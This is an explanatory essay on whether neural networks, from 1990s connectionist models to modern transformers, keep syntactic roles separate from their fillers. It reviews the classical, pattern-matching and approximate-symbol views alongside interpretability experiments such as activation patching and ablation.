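# Emergent Symbols in Neural Networks: Do Learned Representations Keep a Role Separate from What Fills It?

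## Roles, fillers and the inside of a neural network

Artificial neural networks learn from examples and store information in vectors, which are lists of numbers. Symbol systems, such as algebra, formal logic and programming languages, combine discrete units according to rules that apply in the same way whatever the units stand for. Since the 1980s, philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have argued over whether training alone can make a network work like a symbol system, and whether a network has to work that way to handle language, mathematics or logic. The argument used to rest mostly on what networks could and couldn't do, but researchers can now also record and change the vectors inside a trained network.

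### Roles and fillers

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but mean different things. A *role* is a position in a structure, such as the subject, verb or object of a sentence. A *filler* is the item that occupies a role in a given case. "Cats" is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second. *Binding* means recording which filler occupies which role. A *variable*, like the x in y = x + 2, is a role that appears in a rule without a specified filler.

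On paper, word order binds each word to its role, but binding is harder with vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that has one vector for each word and represents a sentence by adding its words' vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Because addition ignores order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as do "4 − 7" and "7 − 4", and no later step can recover the difference from that vector.

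The same problem arises in vision. Suppose a network detects colours and shapes separately. A red apple beside a green pear activates "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and so does a green apple beside a red pear. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of this puzzle back to 1961. They argued that the networks of the time could not bind information flexibly, because training fixed the routes along which information travelled, and they blamed this for the networks' failures to generalise. Most of the evidence from language models is newer than their paper. Any network that tells the two sentences apart must have some code for binding, but researchers still disagree about what kind.

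A repeated word can be counted once, as a word *type*, or once for each inscription, as word *tokens*. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two types and four tokens. The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the distinction in 1906, with the example of the twenty or so occurrences of "the" on a printed page. The distinction matters for binding because in "dogs chase dogs" a single type fills two roles, and the dogs being chased aren't the dogs chasing them. A system that registered only the presence of "dogs" would lose one of the two groups.

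In papers on language models, "token" has a slightly different sense. It refers to a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit. "Random tokens" are items picked at random from the model's fixed vocabulary, each of which is a type in Peirce's terms.

### The identity-rule task

Ordinary sentences are a poor test of binding because fillers and roles are correlated. Cats chase mice far more often than mice chase cats, so a network could get the roles right from what it has learned about cats and mice, without a general ability to tell subjects from objects.

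The identity-rule task removes that help. The sequence "ga ti ga" has the pattern ABA, and "ga ti ti" has the pattern ABB, where A and B are variables that any syllable can fill. In the 1990s, developmental psychologists played such sequences to seven-month-old infants. The infants heard one pattern for a couple of minutes, then heard sequences of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". They paid attention for longer to the sequences that broke the pattern. Because the syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on what they had learned about which syllables tend to follow which.

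In the version for language models, the model has to complete a sequence. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model two complete examples of a pattern and the first two items of a third, using different random tokens in each. After "ga ti ga" and "li na li", the correct completion of "wo fe" is "wo". After "ga ti ti" and "li na na", it is "fe". Because the incomplete sequence is the same in both cases, the model can't find the answer from an association between "wo" and "fe". It has to infer the pattern from the examples and apply it to new items.

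When researchers train a network on the task itself, the items have to be arbitrary during training as well. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) shows how a network can otherwise learn a shortcut. In one condition, half the vocabulary appears only as A and the other half only as B, so the last item of an example is enough to identify the pattern. If it is an A item, the pattern must be ABA. A network can get every training problem right by memorising each item's role, and it will also pass a test built the same way. Li and Webb therefore swap the roles at test time, so that memorised associations lead to wrong answers while the rule still leads to right ones.

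Yang and colleagues think that reliable success with arbitrary tokens already strongly suggests some form of symbol processing. Such success rules out associations between particular items as the explanation, but we have to look inside the network to learn how it arrives at its answers and whether the same internal steps occur for "wo" as for "ga".

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, its *embedding*. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. The basic element of a layer is the unit, or neuron. In a conventional network, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network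 computes in this way at some layer and position for a given input.

Training gradually adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are mostly right, and after that the weights ordinarily stay fixed. The activations are computed anew for each input. If the network records that "cats" is the subject of a particular sentence, it does so in the activations, because that fact applies only to that sentence. The weights can hold only the general method for recording which word is the subject.

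Three designs come up repeatedly in this debate. The simplest is the *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, a stack of layers in which each layer passes its output to the next. A plain MLP receives a whole sequence as one long vector and has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about "cats" at the start of a sentence doesn't automatically carry over to "cats" at the end.

A *recurrent network* takes in one item at a time, using the same weights at every step to update a single vector that serves as its memory. McCoy and colleagues use one that reverses lists of letters. An encoder turns "Q M Z" into one vector, and a decoder has to produce "Z M Q" from that vector alone. The vector must therefore encode both the letters and their order, although a person looking at its numbers would see neither.

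The *transformer* is the design behind today's language models. It keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, and this running vector is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its result to the stream instead of replacing what was there. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes

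h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. At any depth, then, the stream is the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine its prediction of the next token.

The MLP part works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, using *attention heads* that run side by side within a layer. For each position, a head computes three small vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. It then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. In "cats chase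 dogs", a head could bring information about "cats" to the position of "chase".

In small transformers without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found *induction heads*, which use the output of an earlier head to continue a repeated sequence. In the sequence A B C A B, the earlier head marks each position with the token just before it. The induction head at the second B then finds the position marked "after B", which holds C, and raises the score of C as the next token. Because this mechanism relies on literal repetition, it can't by itself complete "wo fe" in the identity-rule task, where "fe" hasn't occurred earlier in the text.

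Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine the source, while the value determines the content. The architecture therefore allows a head to select a position because of its role and copy whatever is there, which is close to what a variable does. But a head could also select a position because of the particular word in it.

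A transformer also has plenty of room to keep roles and fillers apart. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with just 64 or 128, so different heads can use parts of the stream that don't interfere with one another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares each stream to an addressable memory where heads store and retrieve information. The comparison aptly describes what a transformer could do, but whether training leads it to use the memory that way for roles is an empirical question.

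### Four ways of looking inside

Researchers mostly use four methods to find out, and the identity-rule task can illustrate all of them.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, for example whether the last item of a sequence is an A or a B. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is available at that place in the network. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may never use that information.

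*Patching* replaces part of a network's activations on one input with those from another input, runs the rest of the computation, and measures the change in the output. Yang and colleagues used pairs like "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga". Both end in "ga", but the last "ga" is the A of an ABA pattern in the first and the B of an ABB pattern in the second. If transferring the activation at that last "ga" makes the model switch to the answer for the other pattern, the activation must have carried information about the role, because the syllable was the same.

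*Ablation* disables a component, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A large drop suggests that the network needs the component for the task. Almost any damage eventually lowers performance, so Yang and colleagues compared the effect with that of disabling other heads in the same layers.

In *representational similarity analysis*, researchers record the activations for many inputs, compute how similar each pair is, and compare the resulting table with the one a hypothesis predicts. If the activations encode roles, those for all items in role A should be similar, whatever the syllable. If they encode syllables, those for "ga" should be similar in either role. The method comes from neuroscience, where, according to *Representational geometry*, it appeals to researchers because they can compare two systems without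 working out which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other.

Patching and ablation change the network, while probes and similarity analysis only observe it. Researchers disagree about how much they can establish with any of these four methods.

### One representation or many?

Researchers can use these tools to address the old argument with experiments. They can test whether a network uses one representation of a role for all fillers or a separate response for each combination of role and filler.

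A network could solve the binding problem by using a separate vector for each combination of word and role. It would have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, and would add up the vectors for the combinations in a sentence. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then have different representations. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, however, the network would need 200,000 vectors, whereas a scheme with one vector per word and one per role needs 10,020 and a way of combining them. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely, partly for this reason, that language models use separate vectors. The count isn't decisive, since a network might need vectors only for the combinations that are common in its training data.

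A sharper test is to give the network a new combination, such as a word in the subject role that it has seen only as an object. If the network has one representation of the subject role, it should be able to use the word as a subject immediately, and a patch that carries the role from one sentence to another should work whatever the words are. If it has a separate response for each combination, it should handle the new one only to the extent that the word resembles words it has already seen as subjects. Researchers use the term *filler invariance*, or role-filler independence, when a role is represented, and has its effects, in the same way whatever fills it. A network's representation of a role might also be largely shared but shift a little from filler to filler.

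There are three competing views on whether neural networks keep roles separate from their fillers, and on what it would mean if they did. On the classical view, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended in 1988, structured thought requires symbols, so a network capable of it must implement a symbol system. On the pattern-matching view, networks respond to the whole content of an input, and symbols are at most a useful summary of what they do. On the approximate-symbol view, networks implement symbol structures approximately in their vectors, and the match becomes exact only in a limit.

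## The classical view: structured thought needs symbols

The classical view is mainly a theory of the human mind. During the 1980s, connectionists proposed that networks of simple units could explain thought without symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that such networks could not. They were asking whether, at the level where a mind represents the world, its representations have parts that mental processes use. Neither of them denied that the brain is a network.

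### What makes a system classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two claims. The first is that representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are atomic and others consist of parts, and the meaning of a complex representation depends on what its parts mean and how they are combined. Fodor called a system of such representations a *language of thought*. The second claim is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" applies to anything of that form, however long or unfamiliar P and Q are.

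"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two simple machines. One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Both get from A&B to A, but the expression on the tape contains an "A", whereas the node has no parts. Only the node's label has parts, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. Spreading the node over many units doesn't help, since a pattern across a thousand units can still be a single representation without meaningful parts.

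The classical view requires the relation between a symbol and the larger expression that contains it to correspond to some physical relation in the brain, and this physical structure must cause the system's behaviour. By this standard, a neural network is a classical system only if its vectors can be described as combinations of roles and fillers and its later steps depend on those roles and fillers.

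### From John and the girl to a dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn give four arguments that minds are classical. The first is from *productivity*, the capacity to form indefinitely many thoughts, which a finite mind could have only by building them from a limited stock of parts. Connectionists could deny that people have this capacity. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed out that people can hardly process a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is also recursive and is easy to understand. People also do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in their memory rather than their knowledge of the language. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't want their case to depend on idealising the capacity as unlimited, which their opponents rejected,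 so they moved on to an argument that doesn't need this idealisation.

*Systematicity* means that the ability to handle one arrangement of parts comes with the ability to handle related arrangements of the same parts. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist who memorises a phrase book, however, could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers can say both because they know that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought is systematic too, including in animals. They were prepared to bet that an animal able to pick out the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick out the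 one where the triangle is larger than the square.

The argument counts directly against a network that has a separate vector for each combination of role and filler. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a proposal of this kind by the connectionist Geoffrey Hinton. If "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" are both primitive, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has-a-handle", and a mind could have one without the other.

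Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from *compositionality*. Related sentences have related meanings, which requires a word to contribute roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Words in idioms don't do this, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, had suggested that a network would represent "coffee" differently in different contexts, and that these representations would only resemble one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stands for a slightly different relation in each premise, it's unclear why the conclusion should follow. Anyone who holds that a network's roles shift a little from filler to filler still has to explain how much they can shift before such inferences fail.

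The last argument is about *inferential coherence*. People who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R". In a network of atomic nodes, these inferences use separate connections, so the network could make either one without the other. It could even simplify only premises with an odd number of parts.

The later debate mostly concerns systematicity. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma, given below with its assumptions written out.

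1. Thought is systematic.
2. A theory of the mind's architecture has to explain why thought is systematic, by identifying something that makes it so.
3. If a network's representations have no parts that its processes respond to, its architecture allows unsystematic minds as readily as systematic ones, and therefore doesn't explain systematicity.
4. If its representations do have such parts, the network implements a classical system and is not an alternative to one.
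5. Therefore a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a classical system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that someone could build a network that has a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". But someone could just as easily build a network with gaps from the same materials, and Fodor and Pylyshyn want to know what ensures that nature produces only systematic minds. A single systematic network doesn't explain this, and neither does a language model that passes every test of systematicity. A connectionist would have to show why networks of that kind turn out systematic, perhaps because of how they learn.

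Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that neural networks could implement symbol systems. They thought connectionism would then explain little about thinking, much as biophysics explains little about it. For artificial networks, finding such an implementation would be a substantial discovery. Nobody writes a symbol system into a language model, so if the model implements one, training must have produced it.

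### How philosophers replied

Some critics rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of connectionism. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so the two camps could not be disagreeing mainly about whether structure exists. This is a fair objection to the example of the machine with the "A&B" node. The dilemma remains, though, because Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a network with real structure falls under the fourth premise instead of the third.

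David Chalmers objected in 1990 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if sound, would show that no neural network, including the brain, could support systematic thought. They accept that a network can implement a classical system and would then be systematic, but their argument applies equally to that network. Chalmers traced the mistake to treating a network as a collection of atomic nodes, which leaves out networks that spread a structured representation over many units.

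Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that an implementing network owes its systematicity to the classical design it carries out. This saves their argument only if networks cannot be systematic in any other way. They supported that premise by claiming that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that produced pervasive systematicity. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and connectionists soon proposed candidates. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several, including networks by Jordan Pollack, Smolensky and Chalmers, and adds that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, for instance, rejected Smolensky's vector code because, they argued, its constituents had no causal role.

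Philosophers have also objected that the classical view doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could have one category of noun phrases for subjects and another for objects, and list "John" only in the first. It would still operate on symbols, but it would generate "John loves the girl" and not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn mention evidence from Steven Pinker that children never pass through a stage where they treat the internal structure of subjects and objects differently. Symbols alone don't explain why children learn grammars like this, so a classicist has to add that learners prefer a single shared category. The classical view still has an advantage, because a shared category makes a grammar simpler, whereas being systematic doesn't make a network of atomic nodes any simpler. But the advantage is one of degree, and a connectionist could try to match it with a network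 whose learning procedure favours shared representations.

People may also be less systematic than the argument assumes. Most people can make sense of "the lecturer cancelled the class", but it's less obvious that they have any definite thought when they hear "the class cancelled the lecturer". A classicist can restrict the claim to fillers of the same type, but then needs a way to identify types that doesn't depend on which fillers people can exchange. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves say it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. If human systematicity has limits, a network with similar limits might be a better model of the mind than a perfect symbol system.

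### The digit that never changed

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the dispute into a question about learning that could be tested on a computer. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he argued that standard networks can't learn to apply a rule to arbitrary new items in the way people do, though he did not deny that they can represent a rule.

His simplest example is the identity function, f(x) = x, where the output copies the input. He used a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, so each input was a string of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 strings, it learned to copy them. He then trained it only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given a string of ones, the network changed the last digit to 0. Marcus tried other learning rates, more hidden units and extra layers, but the network still failed.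 In informal tests with shorter strings, adults consistently copied the final 1.

The cause lies in how *back-propagation*, the standard training method, adjusts the weights. After each example, the weight of a connection changes by

Δw = η × δ × a

where η is the learning rate, δ is the error signal at the receiving unit and a is the activity of the sending unit. Suppose that η is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. A connection from an input unit with activity 1 then changes by 0.05. A connection from an input unit with activity 0 changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0, which is 0. In even numbers the last input digit is always 0, so the connections from that unit keep the random weights they started with, however long the training lasts.

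On the output side, the error signal at unit j is

δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ × (1 − oⱼ)

where tⱼ is the target for that unit and oⱼ its actual output. The targets and outputs of other units don't appear in the equation. As the first nine output units learn to copy, their success does nothing to make the tenth one copy as well. The tenth had a target of 0 in every training example, so it learned to produce 0 regardless of the input. Marcus calls these two facts input independence and output independence, or *training independence* for short. Output units can still affect one another indirectly, through the hidden units they share, but in his simulations this was not enough.

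Marcus grants that the network's answer is reasonable. The last digit was never 1 in its training data, so 0 was a sound statistical guess, though not the one people make.

*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a network that failed this kind of test even though it had already used every unit the test switched on. Marcus trained it both to copy four-digit strings and to invert them, turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, with an extra input indicating the task. The network practised inverting on all sixteen strings, including those ending in 1, but practised copying only on strings ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111. Experience with a filler in one task did not enable the network to treat it like the others in a second task.

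Networks that handle words had the same problem. Marcus trained a recurrent network with one unit per word on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People continue with "blicket", but the network did not. According to Marcus, training it on 999 words would not help it with the thousandth.

In another simulation, Marcus trained the network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan. Given "John blickets", it predicted both "Mary" and "Susan", each with an activation of about 0.70. Marcus then trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone. Its prediction of "Susan" rose and its prediction of "Mary" fell. A person who hears that John blickets Susan doesn't become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary" as a sentence. The network had treated the two names alike because they had occurred in the same contexts, and it stopped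 doing so when the contexts began to differ. Anyone who tests a network only once, after balanced training, could easily mistake such equal treatment for systematicity.

Marcus's conclusion applies to networks that use several units for a variable and train the connections of each unit separately. If a single unit represents the whole variable, and its activity represents the value, one connection with a weight of 1 can copy any number, including numbers absent from training. Marcus accepts that this network generalises, and says it does so because it implements an operation over a variable. The transformer is a harder case for his argument because it uses the same learned attention parameters at every position, and where a head attends is separable from what it copies. A transformer that has learned to copy one word might therefore copy another without separate training, but Marcus's equations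 don't settle whether it does.

### Seven-month-olds and the models they inspired

Marcus needed evidence that people generalise freely from few examples to show that the limitation mattered for psychology. Adults can do this, but they have years of experience and can reason deliberately, so he and three colleagues tested infants. Their 1999 study introduced the ABA and ABB sequences of the identity-rule task. Marcus took the results to show that infants can extract an abstract pattern and apply it to new syllables.

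The study had three experiments with sixteen infants each. The researchers measured attention by how long an infant looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker that played the test sentences. In the first experiment, infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when a sentence broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds when a sentence followed it. Fifteen of the sixteen looked longer when the pattern was broken. The second experiment used syllables chosen so that infants could not rely on a familiar sequence of sounds, such as a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, and the averages were 7.35 and 5.6 seconds. The third compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by detecting one. All sixteen looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern, with averages of 8.5 and 6.4 seconds.

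Marcus and others later found the effect again with sequences of speech, but large replications across several laboratories did not. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four laboratories, and found no difference in looking times. In *ManyBabies 3* (2025), Visser and colleagues tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. They also found no significant effect, and their Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was none. Neither the infants' age nor the experimental method made a difference. *Brief Report* tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence of rule learning.

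Much larger samples now count against the 1999 result, so it can no longer support the claim that infants learn algebraic rules within minutes. The equations of training independence don't depend on that result, and neither does the observation that adults can complete "a blicket is a". But it's now much more plausible that people acquire this ability gradually, which makes it easier to argue that learning produces it.

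The infant study prompted at least nine models within a year, by Marcus's count, many of them meant to show that networks could do what the infants had apparently done. He examined each one and concluded that the successful ones contained an operation over variables, whether or not their designers described it that way. Thomas Shultz gave his network one input unit for each position in the sentence, with an activity of 1 for "ga", 3 for "li" and 7 for "ni", so a single connection could copy whatever syllable came first. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained theirs with an external teacher that checked whether two syllables were the same, so the teacher contained the rule. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus built two versions, and only the one that could store items and compare them with the current input succeeded.

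A model by Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes fits this pattern less well. It kept some weights fixed during the test and learned new sentences faster if they followed the old pattern. Marcus concedes that it arguably reproduces the original results, but he objects that it relies on particular syllables, such as which one tends to come last. He also reports that infants in a further experiment behaved differently from the model. His objection again depends on infant looking times, so the failed replications weaken it too.

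Elman suggested another remedy, representing each word by a pattern over many shared units so that new words would consist of familiar features. Marcus replied that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network has to represent several words at once. If four words have the codes 1010, 0101, 1100 and 0011, activating the first two together gives 1111, and so does activating the last two. This is the binding problem again, and it arises only if the network must represent several words in the same set of units. A transformer avoids much of it on the input side by keeping a separate vector for each position.

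Marcus's verdict on these models depends partly on what he counts as a variable. Shultz presented his network as an alternative to rules, while Marcus thought its units and connections implemented one. In his 1998 paper, Marcus suggests settling such cases by comparing the network's predictions with those of a symbolic program and checking whether the network's intermediate states map onto the program's. With the small networks of the 1990s, comparing predictions was usually easier. Researchers now have far better tools for comparing intermediate states, since they can probe and patch the activations of a trained model.

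### The language of thought in 2023

In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend a language of thought without relying on a guarantee of systematicity. They describe it by six properties that tend to occur together. It has discrete constituents, roles that are independent of their fillers, predicates that take arguments, and logical operators such as "not" and "or". Its representations can enter into many kinds of inference, and their content is abstract, so it doesn't depend on how a thing looks or sounds. Their evidence comes from object perception, infant and animal reasoning, automatic judgements in adults, and computational models of learning. They argue that a common format best explains why these properties appear together in such different areas.

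This thesis is more modest than the one from 1988. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that the mind may also use images, associations and representations like those in deep neural networks, so their thesis can still hold if some human thinking is unsystematic. It is also easier to apply to artificial networks, because researchers can look for each property separately. A network could have role-filler independence for some roles and still lack, say, logical operators.

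In a published reply, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Gary Lupyan (2023) disputes the evidence about people. He argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators each lead to predictions that fit human cognition poorly. He thinks the language-of-thought hypothesis describes how thought ought to work. If he is right about role-filler independence, a network whose roles change with their fillers would resemble people in that respect.

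In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates the claim that thought has structured representations from the claim that thinking is computation over symbols. He accepts the first, which he takes Quilty-Dunn and colleagues to be defending, and rejects the second. The two correspond roughly to the pair of claims Fodor and Pylyshyn used to define a classical system, and testing them in a neural network requires different evidence. A probe that reads roles and fillers from the network's activations can provide evidence about the first. To support the second, researchers would have to show that the network's later computations treat a role the same way whatever fills it.

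## The pattern-matching view: content always matters

Lupyan's doubts about the language of thought belong to a tradition going back to the connectionists whom Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. On the pattern-matching view, a network responds to everything in its input at once, including the particular words. If its responses follow a rule, that's because many similar cases have shaped its weights in the same way, and no part of the network stores or applies the rule. People who hold this view usually think the same is true of human minds.

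### Rules without a rule

The best-known early example is a network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to turn the sounds of an English verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense, using one set of connections for all verbs. "Walk", "jump" and "play" have little in common except that they take "-ed". During training, their differences change the weights in different directions, while the shared ending strengthens the same connections each time, so the network learns to add "-ed" to most new verbs too. The same connections also produce "slept", "kept" and "wept", which resemble one another and end much as regular verbs do. A theory with one rule and a list of exceptions doesn't explain this resemblance, because the exceptions needn't be alike.

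In such a network, the ending depends less on how a verb sounds as the verbs that take "-ed" become more varied. With enough variety, the network would behave almost as if it had a rule with a variable for the stem. But a true rule over variables would add the ending to any stem, while the network's response to an unusual stem still depends on which familiar verbs that stem resembles. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network garbled some unfamiliar verbs.

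McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, made the same objection to theories that explain thinking as probabilistic inference over structured hypotheses. They called the structures in these theories "occasionally useful but often misleading", and believed that the structures had no real basis in the processes that produce language and thought. McCoy and colleagues call this position *eliminative*, because it would remove symbols from theories of the mind. Eliminativists accept that much of what people do looks rule-governed, but they argue that a single process accounts for both the regular cases and the exceptions, so there is no need for a separate system of symbols.

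### Mathematics with pencil and paper

Mathematics seems to be the hardest case for this view, since its rules have no exceptions. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (Lampinen, 2026) defends an answer connectionists gave in 1986. People are good at spotting patterns but not naturally good at logic, so they write symbols down and break a long inference into steps that are each easy to see. Someone who multiplies 34 by 27 on paper only has to recall products of single digits, put them in the right columns and add. With practice, people internalise an approximate version of the written system and need the paper less.

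Lampinen argues that people should be better at formal reasoning than they are if human thought is built on symbol manipulation. In his first published study, people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored near chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish faulty proofs. He draws a similar lesson from AI. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by reasoning in a formal language called Lean, after people had translated the problems by hand. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. In 2026 a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. Lampinen thinks that a sense of which steps look promising drives such work, and that symbols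 are tools for carrying it out and checking it.

These achievements show that a system can do advanced mathematics without reasoning in a formal language. They don't show what its activations encode, which is where a classicist would look for symbols. To replace x with 7 throughout a formula, a reader has to treat every x alike and be able to do the same with y. That is close to the ability Marcus's small networks lacked. If a network learns it by practicing with notation, the network may end up with something like internal variables. Lampinen allows for this, but expects the internal version to remain fallible and graded. In that case, the disagreement is about how much content still matters after the practice.

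### Content effects in logic

Psychologists knew that content affects reasoning long before language models existed. In a task that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most choose the vowel and the even number. They should choose the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer, although the two rules have the same form.

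People's beliefs also interfere with their reasoning. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true. Lupyan reported in 2013 that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number, and that many who classify it correctly still call it "less even" than 400. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Lampinen and others found that language models show similar content effects in logical reasoning.

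A classicist could reply that catching rule-breakers in a bar is a different task from checking whether a rule is true, so people might be using a different abstract rule for each. A better test would keep the task the same and change only an object that does not affect the answer.

### Chicago and the painting

If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting to Ali's north. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that anyone with an abstract model of compass directions should find the two cases equally easy. For a pattern matcher, one could be harder than the other, because "Chicago" brings to mind an outdoor scene with fixed directions, while "painting" suggests a room, where people rarely think about north.

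Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short scenarios in 11 categories, covering directions, movements and changes such as spilling or heating. Some questions asked for the outcome of an action and others for its cause. Each had two possible answers, so guessing would give a score of 50%. The researchers tested 46 language models and 142 people, who each answered 55 questions. People chose the right answer 71% of the time. On compass directions, they scored 64% for distant places and 58% for nearby objects.

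The difference fits the explanation about indoor and outdoor scenes. But people also did better with distant places, 75% to 67%, when the question was about front, behind, left and right, where the explanation predicts that an indoor scene should help. The categories differ in wording as well as in distance, so these averages can't show that the imagined scene causes the differences.

Individual questions show the effect of content more clearly. People and models both answer correctly that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on. When the soup is on the table instead, both tend to miss the expected answer, "colder". Yet people usually choose the table when they are told that the soup got colder and asked where it was. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, and they defended their answers in writing, so inattention alone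 can't explain the mistakes.

Gemma 4 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its preference for the correct answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy, though its own accuracy was only 61%. Across the open models, preferences also helped predict which individual questions people would find hard, even after Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for how common the word sequences were.

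### Which attention heads make a model answer like a person

To find out what produced this match, Studdiford and Lupyan looked for attention heads that respond to content and heads that respond to structure. For each scenario they wrote three variants that changed only irrelevant content, such as "statue" for "painting", and three that changed the relation and with it the correct answer, such as "South of" for "North of". They then patched one head at a time with its activation from a variant. The effect of a patch is

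Δ = D − D*

where D is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, and D* is the same difference after the patch. Suppose D is 3.0. If patching a head with its activation for "statue" lowers this to 1.0, the content effect is 2.0. If patching it with its activation for "South of" lowers it only to 2.5, the abstraction effect is 0.5. The head is more sensitive to content than to structure, by 1.5. Averaging over all scenarios gives each head a place in a ranking.

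The researchers then ablated heads from either end of the ranking. In Gemma 4 12B, removing even a few of the most content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced this similarity less than removing random heads did. Content-sensitive heads also mattered more than abstraction-sensitive ones across 15 models.

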